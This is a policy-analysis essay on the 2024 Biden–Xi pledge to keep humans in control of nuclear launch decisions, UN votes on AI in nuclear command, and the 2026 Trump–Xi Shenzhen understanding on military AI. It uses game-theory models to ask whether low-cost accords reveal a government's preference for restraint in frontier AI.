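Secrecy may be one reason for the delay. China reveals much less than the United States about how it would order and carry out a nuclear strike. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described China as uncommunicative about military affairs "as a matter of principle". Even a general promise about nuclear command invites questions about which steps a human controls and how. Chinese officials may also have feared that talks on AI would extend to the size of their growing arsenal, which they did not want to discuss.

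Secrecy helps explain why China could refuse in Seoul and agree in Lima. The Seoul text covered the information that reaches a leader, so it would have raised questions about early warning, where China is improving its radars and satellites and where AI could be most useful. The Lima text did not address any of this. Sullivan also said in Lima that the pledge was an effort to avoid mistakes rather than a limit on weapons. China may never have changed its position on the broader text and may simply have received an offer it found easier to accept.

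China may also have been bargaining. In May 2024, GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quoted Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, who thought that Beijing shared the American view but might hold back because Washington would not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise China has long made. Lawfare pointed out that the United States was offering nothing new, since it had already committed itself to human control. Negotiators often value an offer less simply because a rival made it, so Chinese officials may have wondered why the Americans wanted the pledge so much.

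If China was holding out for a concession, it doesn't seem to have received a large one. The United States did not promise no first use of nuclear weapons. Xi criticized American export controls at the start of the Lima meeting, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Sullivan defended the controls afterwards and said he would urge the next administration to keep them.

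The change of president may explain why China stopped waiting. Suppose China valued the goodwill from an immediate pledge at 0.3 and a major American concession at 5. With a year of Biden's term left, a 10 percent chance of getting the concession would make waiting worth 0.5. With two months left and the chance down to 2 percent, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and China would do better to agree, even with no change in its view of AI or nuclear weapons.

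China could have saved the pledge for Trump, but it didn't know whether he would want it. It may also have hoped to show the next administration that cooperation was possible. The spokesperson's summary of the Lima meeting mentions the transition between administrations and twice refers to working with Biden's successor. Sullivan said Trump's team had given no assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

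The pledge would be most significant if it reflected a real change in China's view, but that explanation has the least evidence. China had said since 2021 that "relevant weapon systems" must remain under human control, and its UN ambassador repeated the point in March 2024. That wording could already have included nuclear weapons. Chan's colleague Rick Waters also believed that China agreed with the principle before it said so. The pledge probably reflected a change in what China was willing to say, and to whom.

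Sullivan wrote that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would open "daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. Making the pledge jointly with the United States was therefore somewhat costly for China, even if keeping it was not.

### Three things the pledge might signal

The pledge is reasonable evidence that China does not intend to automate its nuclear launch decision. A Chinese government that did intend to could still have made the promise, since nobody can verify it, but continuing to refuse would have been easier. Xi's personal endorsement also makes it harder for a Chinese general to propose automation. The pledge is evidence only about the final launch decision, not the rest of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system.

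The pledge is also evidence that China was willing to cooperate with Washington. China agreed to something the United States had wanted for over a year, at some risk of annoying Russia, while Washington and Beijing were in dispute over chips and Taiwan. If Xi had wanted to let relations cool until Trump took office, he could have met Biden without agreeing to the nuclear statement.

Neither conclusion is strong evidence about frontier restraint. A government can want the lead in AI above all else and still fear an accidental nuclear war, which would destroy its cities and the laboratories and data centers its lead depends on. Keeping humans in charge of the launch decision doesn't reduce those laboratories' supply of chips or delay their models. Both types of government therefore have the same strong reason to make the pledge, and keeping it requires almost equally little of each.

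Some might argue that the evidence carries over indirectly, because a government that is willing to deal with its rival on one danger is more likely to deal on another. How far this argument goes depends on how closely willingness to deal is related to a preference for restraint. Suppose that a government willing to do business with Washington would make the pledge with probability 0.6, and an unwilling one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that 70 percent of restraint-preferring governments are willing, and 60 percent of lead-preferring ones. The probability of the pledge is then

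- 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 from a restraint-preferring government
- 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 from a lead-preferring government

A government willing to make a deal is three times as likely to make the pledge as an unwilling one, but the pledge is weak evidence that a government prefers restraint in frontier AI to keeping a lead. The likelihood ratio is only 0.48/0.44, or about 1.09, so an analyst who began with a 30 percent probability that the government prefers restraint would raise it to 32 percent. If 90 percent of governments that prefer restraint were willing to deal, and only 30 percent of those that prefer a lead, the ratio would be 1.75 and the estimate would rise to 43 percent. Trump's conduct in 2026 makes those percentages hard to believe, since he sought agreements with Xi on trade and AI while rejecting limits on development.

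The pledge required China to give up far less than a cap on AI training would, even though a cap would concern companies whose products anyone can buy. This weakens the more direct argument that, because governments guard nuclear matters more closely than almost anything else, a China that can agree on them should be able to agree on civilian AI. The pledge touched on China's best-kept secrets but did not require China to reveal any of them.

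The pledge might also suggest that both leaders consider AI too unreliable to trust with a grave decision. A leader who thinks so may be more willing to slow AI development, but he may equally conclude that his country needs better AI soon, particularly if he expects the other side to build it first.

All these arguments can be checked against China's refusal in Seoul in September. Few people took it as a sign that Beijing wanted to lead alone in frontier AI, because secrecy, bargaining and dislike of a Western-led forum explained it well enough. If China's preferences on frontier AI had little to do with that refusal, they probably had little to do with its acceptance in Lima in November either.

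US policy allows a similar check. In June 2024, while Washington was still seeking the pledge, a White House official said that the memorandum on AI and national security would aim to preserve the US lead in the technology. Sullivan later wrote that he had "worked hard" to maintain that lead. This doesn't show that the Biden administration preferred a lead to mutual restraint, because a government that preferred restraint but distrusted China might have done the same. But its officials plainly saw no conflict between the pledge and trying to stay ahead.

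## How the human-control principle fared after 2024

A year after Lima, the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to go further than Biden and Xi had. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, a Mexican proposal on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained, although the text quoted their own pledge.

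The resolution combined a principle both governments had already accepted with several demands they had not. It also went to a recorded vote, so it is a better test of what each government would accept than the consensus resolutions of 2024.

### What the Assembly added to the Lima wording

The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) took note of the American and Chinese affirmation and urged other countries to make similar ones. In UN usage, "taking note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The numbered paragraphs went well beyond the affirmation.

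| | Lima pledge (2024) | Resolution 80/23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The Assembly "demands" |
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | All NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI |
| The human role | Control | Control and oversight |
| Limit on machines | None stated | NC3 systems with AI should not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use |
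| Published policy | None | Nuclear-weapon states without a policy should adopt and publish one |
| Reporting | None | States should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they carry it out |
| Follow-up | None | Work on common understandings, and a place on the Assembly's 2026 agenda |
| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Human control applies "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons |

The wider scope of resolution 80/23 matters most for safety, because early-warning software, which the Lima pledge does not cover, would also need human oversight. The Assembly did not specify how close that oversight should be.

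The request to publish is the hardest for a secretive government to meet. The Assembly asked for policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, so a government would have to give at least some idea of how its officers keep control in practice.

The resolution still placed few limits on governments. Its demands are not binding, and it lets states withhold information for national security reasons. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico told the committee, which handles disarmament and international security, that the text created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost. No paragraph limits the development of frontier AI, and the preamble encourages work on AI that could help verify disarmament.

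The new requests would have burdened China more than the United States. Washington had published its policy on human control in 2022 and could have argued that the paragraph on publishing was meant for others, while China had no comparable document. Yet China abstained and the United States voted no, which suggests that the added obligations were not all that mattered.

### How the nuclear powers voted

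Mexico had consulted other governments on its draft since July 2025. Egypt, which voted in favor, later said it regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still had not supported it (the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Mexico stopped weakening the draft while some states still objected, so outsiders could see which states those were.

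The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the final vote a month later.

None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons supported the resolution. Six voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. If having nuclear weapons made no difference to how a country voted, the chance that all nine would be among the 53 countries that opposed or abstained would be about one in 60,000. This calculation is crude because allies often vote together, but it suggests that countries divided mainly by whether they had a nuclear arsenal to manage. A wish to protect a frontier AI industry would not explain the votes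 of North Korea and Pakistan, which had none.

### The allies' explanation

After the committee vote, France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) contains one sentence of criticism, that the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons.

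Unlike the Lima pledge, that commitment also covers the information that reaches a leader. Trump had been back in office for nine months, so his administration was repeating the fuller version of the Biden administration's policy while voting against a resolution on the same subject.

The complaint about AI's benefits cannot fully explain why the United States, Britain and France voted no, because other countries had the same complaint and voted differently. Australia wanted more about opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favor. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

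The three governments may have wanted freedom to use more AI in their own nuclear systems. RSIS took their objection to be about the benefits of AI for NC3, though the joint statement refers only to AI applications in general. The opportunities mentioned in the preamble all concerned disarmament, and nothing in the text supported using AI to improve early warning.

Russia's delegate was more direct, calling the draft premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He also said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion. Unlike the three Western allies, Russia gave no assurance that it would keep humans in control.

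The point about definitions is reasonable, and it applies equally to the Lima statement. Two leaders can leave "human control" undefined and trust each other not to ask for a definition. That is harder once 118 countries have asked for published policies, because any of them can ask what the term means.

### China's abstention

China's reasons are less clear. RSIS reported that they were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but did not quote China. Those states' reasons differed from each other, so China might have agreed with Russia that the discussion was premature, with the Western allies that the text was unbalanced, or with both.

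A statement China made the day before the committee vote offers a clue, although it concerned a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament rather than the Mexican one. China's delegate objected to a uniform standard for nuclear transparency and said each state should decide voluntarily what to reveal, because states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and the threats they face. Pakistan used a similar argument against the Mexican text itself, according to RSIS.

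The same reasoning would give China a motive to resist publishing its policy on AI in nuclear command. It also fits China's 2024 decision to accept the narrow Lima pledge but not the broader Seoul text. This explanation is an inference from China's position on another draft, but it accounts for more of the record than a sudden change of mind about human control would.

Abstaining also let China avoid the diplomatic problems of voting either way. A vote against the resolution would have put China in a small minority opposing a text that cited Xi's own pledge, and most of the countries on the other side were developing countries whose support China wants at the UN. A vote in favor would have invited questions about China's doctrine.

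### Why the resolution lost their support

The votes could mean that Washington and Beijing had given up the principle of human control, that they rejected what Mexico had added to it, or that they disliked being asked by the General Assembly.

The first explanation has the least support. The United States repeated the principle, in broader wording than the Lima agreement's, in the same statement that explained its "no" vote. A government can repeat a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so the statement doesn't prove that the Trump administration would keep this one. But if the administration had wanted to drop the commitment, it could have explained its vote without mentioning the principle, as Russia did. For China, the evidence is mostly the lack of any sign that it had withdrawn the pledge.

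Mexico's additions better explain why states withheld support, particularly China. All nine nuclear-armed states did so, which supports this explanation because the demands about NC3 applied only to them. RSIS suggested that nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This explanation is more speculative for the United States, Britain and France, because their statement did not criticize the requests to publish or report.

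Dislike of the forum clearly influenced Russia and may have influenced the United States. In early November the American delegate told the committee that nuclear disarmament was being held back by China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, not by a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. The delegate also accused China of building up its nuclear forces "opaquely". Washington evidently saw little value in the resolution, although a government with that complaint might have welcomed its call for China to publish its policy.

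The three Western allies do not seem to have objected to Mexico's sponsorship of Resolution 80/23. Mexico supports the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the allies reject, and they criticized several other drafts that day for referring to it. But Resolution 80/23 does not mention the treaty, and the allies did not complain about Mexico in their statement.

The documents suggest that the nuclear powers kept the principle but refused to let the Assembly expand on it, though the evidence is clearer for the United States than for China. The documents are poor evidence of either country's views on frontier restraint, because a government could have objected to every addition for reasons unrelated to how fast its companies develop AI.

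### The American reversal on military AI

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States voted against it, after supporting a similar one in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A third resolution that day concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the votes on all three.

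| Resolution | Result (for–against–abstaining) | United States | China | France and United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

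Britain and France, the United States' two closest nuclear allies, sided with it on nuclear command but not on the other texts. On military AI, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no. Britain and France almost certainly voted in favor, as did China. This suggests that nuclear secrecy or doctrine can explain the American vote against the nuclear command text, while the vote against the military AI text came from the Trump administration's particular views on AI and the UN.

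The United States' *Explanation of vote* on military AI supports that interpretation. The administration said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and feared that the resolution would lead to a global regime with central control over AI and American forces. It also said that letting the UN determine AI's future would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

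The resolution required very little. It called on states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and it set up three days of informal discussions in 2026, with a summary for the next session. The United States objected mainly to what these discussions might lead to. A government can coherently oppose a harmless text for that reason, so an observer can't measure its objection by what the text would require.

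In the same statement, the administration praised American policy on autonomous weapons and welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It was therefore willing to discuss military AI with governments of its choosing. Its later agreement with Xi in Shenzhen is consistent with that position.

Trump's delegation could easily reverse the American vote because it did not have to withdraw from anything, give notice or face a penalty. When Trump's first administration left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, by contrast, it had to give six months' notice and state its reasons. The 2025 text was also new, so the United States could vote against it without formally renouncing its earlier vote.

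The 2024 vote therefore did almost nothing to constrain the United States. A commitment constrains a government when the government would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. If a new president would lose 0.1 by breaking a commitment and gain 0.5 by taking a different position, the president will break it. For the vote on military AI, the loss may have been even smaller, because few Americans knew about the first vote and hardly any would have punished a president for changing it.

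The Biden administration was probably sincere in its 2024 vote, since it had worked on norms for military AI, including its own declaration in 2023. The vote was evidence of that administration's views, but observers who treated it as a lasting American position overestimated how much a vote can bind the next government.

The Lima pledge was just as easy to drop, but the Trump administration kept the principle, probably because it would have gained nothing by dropping it. No American leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so in the example above the gain from breaking the commitment would be zero or less. The commitment that survived was the one the new president had no wish to break, which is what one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements.

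### Votes and talks in 2026

The Assembly may have voted again on either subject since 2025. It put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, and it was due to receive a summary of the discussions on military AI. If China supported a second nuclear text that still asked states to publish their policies, its 2025 abstention would look more like caution about a new subject than firm opposition. If it supported only a text without that request, a desire to keep its policies secret would better explain the abstention.

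The General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported 163 states in favor in its announcement *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, one fewer than the previous December. Support for discussing the subject remained broad, but the total does not show whether the United States or China had changed position.

Governments at separate UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in November 2026 to continue negotiating. Opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). News of the agreement came two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, by the American account, the two had agreed on their own rule about military AI.

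### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The public evidence for that agreement comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". AsiaOne reported that Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

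He described its scope in more than one way. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but in the same answer said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would have very different effects. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire at a target automatically because a human might react too slowly. A rule that required a human in every military decision would forbid that mode, but a rule about launching major operations would not affect it. The second rule would probably not affect a swarm of drones that chose their own targets either, as long as an officer had ordered the attack.

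The narrowest version requires almost nothing new from either government. Generals and political leaders already decide when to launch major operations, and neither government is known to want to give up that power. Compliance would quickly become harder if "involved" meant approving each target, but Bessent did not say it meant that.

The Chinese account does not confirm any of these versions. Xi's call for human control of AI, in Xinhua's readout, could cover military decisions, but the readout does not mention them. It attributes the call to Xi, while using "the two sides agreed" for a different item, drawing up an action plan for the relationship.

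Beijing may have left out a real agreement, as it left out other subjects discussed in Shenzhen. Bessent may also have made a general exchange about human control sound more definite than it was. He had accompanied Trump and had reason to present the trip as a success, but inventing an agreement that China could publicly deny would have been risky. Most likely, the leaders did endorse human control in some form, and Bessent added the military details in his own words.

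Bessent cited no written text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. So there is no agreed definition of a major operation and no known way to check what either military does. The action plan in the Chinese readout could eventually provide some of these details, although it was announced as a plan for the whole US–China relationship.

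The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than the Lima pledge but provides for less human authority. The Lima pledge was for human "control" of one decision. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in many decisions, which could mean only that someone presses a button. The Lima pledge is also better documented, because both governments published it.

Neither country had accepted similar limits elsewhere, which makes the understanding less surprising. In December 2025 the United States opposed the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A private understanding with Xi let him support human control without giving the UN a role or accepting anyone else's definition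 of the term.

Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that competition would not affect it. In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead in AI, which he called the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He clearly did not expect the promise about military decisions to slow those laboratories.

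## Do low-cost accords reveal anything about frontier restraint?

Bessent did not expect the Shenzhen understanding to slow American laboratories, and a skeptic would say the same of every accord since Woodside. The skeptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keeping the accords costs either government little.
2. Governments of both types would therefore sign them.
3. The accords do not concern the development of frontier AI.
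4. So a signature barely changes the odds that a government prefers restraint to a lead.

Low-cost accords probably reveal nothing about frontier restraint. Game theorists have shown that cheap talk can be informative and can even prevent an arms race, so an accord's low cost doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, although people often assume it does. Whether cheap talk tells an observer anything about frontier restraint depends mostly on what each type of government wants its rival to believe.

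### Costs that come later

The accords required little of either government at the time, but a government that breaks a promise can suffer for it later. Sartori (2003), in *The Might of the Pen*, modeled diplomacy as cheap talk between states that keep dealing with one another. In the model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so states have a reason not to lie even when no law binds them.

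According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theorists have studied either speakers who can lie freely or speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. A government that cares about its reputation is somewhere between these extremes.

Reputational risk makes a promise informative only if one type of government is more likely to break it. Suppose a government loses 2 units of reputation if it is caught breaking its word, and the chance of getting caught is one half. A lead-preferring government might break a promise to cap AI training with probability 0.8, and a restraint-preferring one with probability 0.1. Their expected losses are then 0.8 and 0.1, and the difference of 0.7 is large enough to deter some lead-preferring governments from signing. For the Lima pledge, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.01, since neither type wants a machine to launch its missiles,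 so the expected losses would differ by only 0.01.

A government can comply with all the existing accords while racing to build the most capable AI. Even a government that wants the lead can sign them without lying, because they contain no statement about frontier development that would be false coming from it.

Leaders may also face blame at home for breaking an assurance, although the experiments Yoder cited found this blame weaker than for abandoning a threat, or absent altogether. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) argues that there is very little direct evidence that publics care about reputation costs at all. It proposes that when a situation is unclear, citizens fall back on their general outlook on foreign affairs. An American who already values toughness toward China might therefore approve of a president who broke a promise to Beijing.

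Blame from abroad has also been mild so far. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN text on military AI much like one it had supported the year before, and Xi still met Trump three times in 2026. This is a weak test, because the United States broke no promise to China by changing its vote.

The best argument that these accords can constrain governments later is that their wording can become a norm. Officials copy a phrase from a leaders' statement into their own rules, and other governments cite it when they ask for more. Mexico, for example, cited the Lima pledge in a resolution that asked for much more than the pledge did. China's long delay before Lima and the American objections to harmless UN texts suggest that both governments expect words to have consequences, so it would be wrong to assume that they give up nothing by signing.

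But the consequences they seem to fear are mostly questions about nuclear secrets and a larger role for the UN. A government that prefers restraint may dislike these consequences as much as one that prefers a lead, so they don't help an observer tell the two apart.

Some evidence would show that the accords have become costly in a way relevant to frontier restraint. A ministry might delay an AI project and cite an accord as the reason. Leaked papers might show officials worrying that a planned model would look like a breach. One government might suspend cooperation after catching the other in a violation, or a legislature might hold hearings on a broken promise. An observer would still have to ask whether a government determined to lead had more to fear from these consequences than one that wanted mutual restraint.

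### When costless talk is informative

Even if there were no later costs, the two types might still say different things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that can offer a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally is able, she will enjoy the demanding job and be bored by the easy one, but if she isn't, the demanding job will make her miserable. Only Sally knows how able she is, but the company can ask her, because lying would put her in the wrong job.

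Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so the company learns nothing by asking. Sally still gives up nothing by talking, but she no longer wants the company to know the truth.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), talk can reveal everything the speaker knows if speaker and listener have the same interests, but nothing if their interests are directly opposed. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the speaker would like to mislead the listener a little. They found that the speaker can honestly report only a range in which the truth lies.

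Suppose a government's readiness for restraint is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and its rival wants to match that number. The government wants the rival to go 0.1 further than that. If the government could announce any number, it would exaggerate by 0.1, the rival would learn to subtract 0.1, and the government would then exaggerate more.

The government can, however, credibly say whether its readiness is above or below 0.3. The rival responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A government at 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". A government at 0.5 wants 0.6, so it truthfully says "above". A government below 0.3 could exaggerate only by saying "above", which would raise the response too far. But if the government wanted a response 0.25 or more above its own readiness,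 even this crude report would not be credible.

Diplomats' vagueness can therefore be a sign of honesty, and someone might defend the AI accords this way. "We take the risks of AI seriously" could truthfully mean that a government is somewhere in the upper range. But a lead-preferring government wants its rival to hold back completely, however little it plans to hold back itself. It loses nothing if the rival overestimates its good intentions, so, like Sally when the demanding job pays well, it is tempted to exaggerate without limit.

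Hostile statements can be easier to believe than friendly ones. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modeled crises in which a threatened state can seek new allies, build up its arms or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. In the model, an adversary's costless statements can change what others believe about its intentions. A plausible reason is that a threat risks provoking these reactions, so a government won't make one lightly. A friendly statement about AI safety carries no comparable risk.

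### A promise that either type would make

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises can be worthless even between players who would both be best off cooperating. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who can catch a stag only by hunting together but can each catch rabbits alone. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
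|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis expects Calliope to hunt stag, Artemis will too, since she gets 9 instead of 8. Her promise to hunt stag is what Farrell and Rabin call "self-committing": if Calliope believes it, Artemis has a reason to keep it. But if Artemis is nervous and plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because without competition she catches 8 worth of rabbits instead of 7. She would make the same promise whatever she planned to do, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

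A government that prefers restraint is in the same position. In the earlier example, it gets 2 if it presses on while its rival holds back, and 1 if both press on. So even if it wants a deal but expects it to fail, it has a reason to talk the other side into restraint. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this question with 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds of games like the stag hunt for money, with players randomly paired again after each round. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked a written message saying which option they intended to choose. In others, the sender chose before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other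 does.

| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promisers who then cooperated | Receivers who cooperated after a promise | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

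Aumann's prediction failed badly when people sent the message before choosing whether to cooperate. Promises raised joint cooperation from 16 to 86 percent of rounds, although in the riskiest version cooperating made sense only if a player was at least seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate. If Washington and Beijing both preferred restraint, and each knew that the other did, even a promise with no legal force might help them a great deal.

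The order of choices and messages mattered. When senders chose before sending their messages, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and the other two stayed mixed. Under the most cautious statistical test, this treatment did not differ significantly from having no messages. The AI accords may be closer to this case, because companies in both countries had begun building data centers for the next models before their leaders met.

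It may also matter that both leaders make promises. Charness describes an earlier experiment in which both players sent messages. They promised to cooperate 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent, compared with 19 percent without messages. With the same payoffs but a single sender, Charness found joint cooperation in 84 percent of rounds. The difference might come from the number of senders or the people who took part.

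For someone trying to infer a government's type, though, the promises matter more than what happened next. Players with stag-hunt payoffs, who represent governments that prefer restraint, promised to cooperate 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, who represent governments that prefer a lead. A promise therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, enough to raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to 34 percent.

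Even this may overstate how much low-cost accords reveal. The players knew each other's payoffs, so those in the prisoner's dilemma had little chance of deceiving anyone and sometimes didn't try. A government whose ranking of outcomes is secret has much more to gain from a false promise.

Making a threat or promise might also change the party that makes it. In a laboratory game about keeping competitors out of a market, Tingley and Walter found that costless threats deterred opponents in early rounds, and that players who made threats became more eager to fight. If promises of restraint worked the same way, signing an accord might make a government slightly more inclined to hold back. That would be a good reason to sign accords, but it would not help an observer work out what the government had wanted beforehand.

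### Talk that averts an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) offers the most hopeful theoretical result for supporters of the accords. In its model, two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon, and each knows only its own cost of building. Almost every government would prefer that neither build, but none wants to be the only one without the weapon. A very few have costs so low that they would build regardless of what the other did.

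Those few can be enough to start a race. A government with slightly higher costs fears meeting one of them and builds to be safe. Governments with somewhat higher costs now have two groups to fear, so they build too, and the same reasoning then applies to governments with still higher costs. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which every government builds, making an arms race certain even though nearly all of them would have preferred to avoid one.

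They then let both governments send a costless message, friendly or tough, before deciding. They treat an arms control treaty that nobody can enforce as exactly this kind of talk. One might expect every government to send the friendly message and every government to ignore it. But there is an equilibrium in which the messages work:

| Messages | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Both friendly | The most aggressive governments build, and the peaceful ones hold back |
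| One friendly, one tough | Both build |
| Both tough | Neither builds |

Two tough messages lead to peace because they come from governments between the peaceful and the aggressive, which want above all to do whatever the other side does. Talking tough lets these governments find out for certain what will happen, but it also leads to more arms races. Peaceful governments send friendly messages to avoid those races. The most aggressive governments also send friendly messages, because they want the other side to leave itself unarmed. Since the governments in the middle don't send friendly messages, peaceful governments can risk trusting one, provided that aggressive governments are rare enough.

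For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a government loses 1.5 if it alone lacks the weapon and gains 0.0016 if it alone has it. These values satisfy the model's conditions. About 5 percent of governments then belong to the aggressive group, 3 percent talk tough, and 92 percent are peaceful. Talk raises the chance that neither side builds the weapon from zero to about 85 percent.

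Yet a friendly message doesn't help an observer tell a peaceful government from an aggressive one, because both are certain to send it (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). The message only rules out the 3 percent of governments that would have talked tough, which slightly raises the probability that the sender is aggressive, from 5.0 to 5.2 percent. In this model, an agreement can be extremely useful without revealing whether the other side is waiting to exploit it.

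The useful part of the result may not apply to frontier AI. It requires governments that would build regardless to be very rare, but the analyst in the running example gives China's government a 70 percent chance of being lead-preferring. Baliga and Sjöström note that talking beforehand doesn't help when each side is known to prefer arming whatever the other does. Their model also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and another in which talk avoids a race only about half the time.

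They illustrate the three kinds of behavior with historical cases. Britain hoped that sincere talks in 1912 would stop a naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit of 35 percent of the British fleet, which he did not intend to respect. The British knew that his real strength was hard to judge, but thought the risk worth taking. An observer who judged Germany by its willingness to sign would have trusted it more in 1935 than in 1912.

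The paper's example of a leader who talked tough but was open to a deal is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Trump could be the same kind of leader, so his talk of beating China is weaker evidence against a preference for restraint than it sounds. Similarly, both the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments in the model would call for human control of AI, as Xi does.

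### Accords on a different subject

The premise that the accords do not concern frontier development is almost entirely true. The nearest exceptions are the American readout from Woodside, which mentioned "advanced AI systems", and Bessent's plan to discuss how each country tests models before release. Both concern what officials would discuss and do not commit anyone to slow development.

A better objection is that signing an accord on any danger from AI suggests that a government takes such dangers seriously, and it would have little reason to want frontier restraint if it didn't. Some governments may think the dangers are imaginary and prefer an open race to mutual restraint. An accord could be evidence that a government isn't one of these, even if it doesn't help distinguish between the two main types.

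Suppose the analyst gives China's government a 30 percent chance of being restraint-preferring, 50 percent of being lead-preferring and 20 percent of being unconcerned about AI. These three types of government would sign an easy accord with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. If the government signs, the chances become 33, 53 and 14 percent, so the estimates for restraint and for a lead each rise by about three points. The analyst has learned that the government is probably worried about AI, but not whether it would respond by slowing down or by trying to take the lead.

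Trump accepted a dialogue on AI's risks in the same month that he dismissed existential fears about it, which suggests that 0.60 is too low for the probability that an unconcerned government would sign. If that probability is 0.85, the estimate for restraint rises only to about 31 percent.

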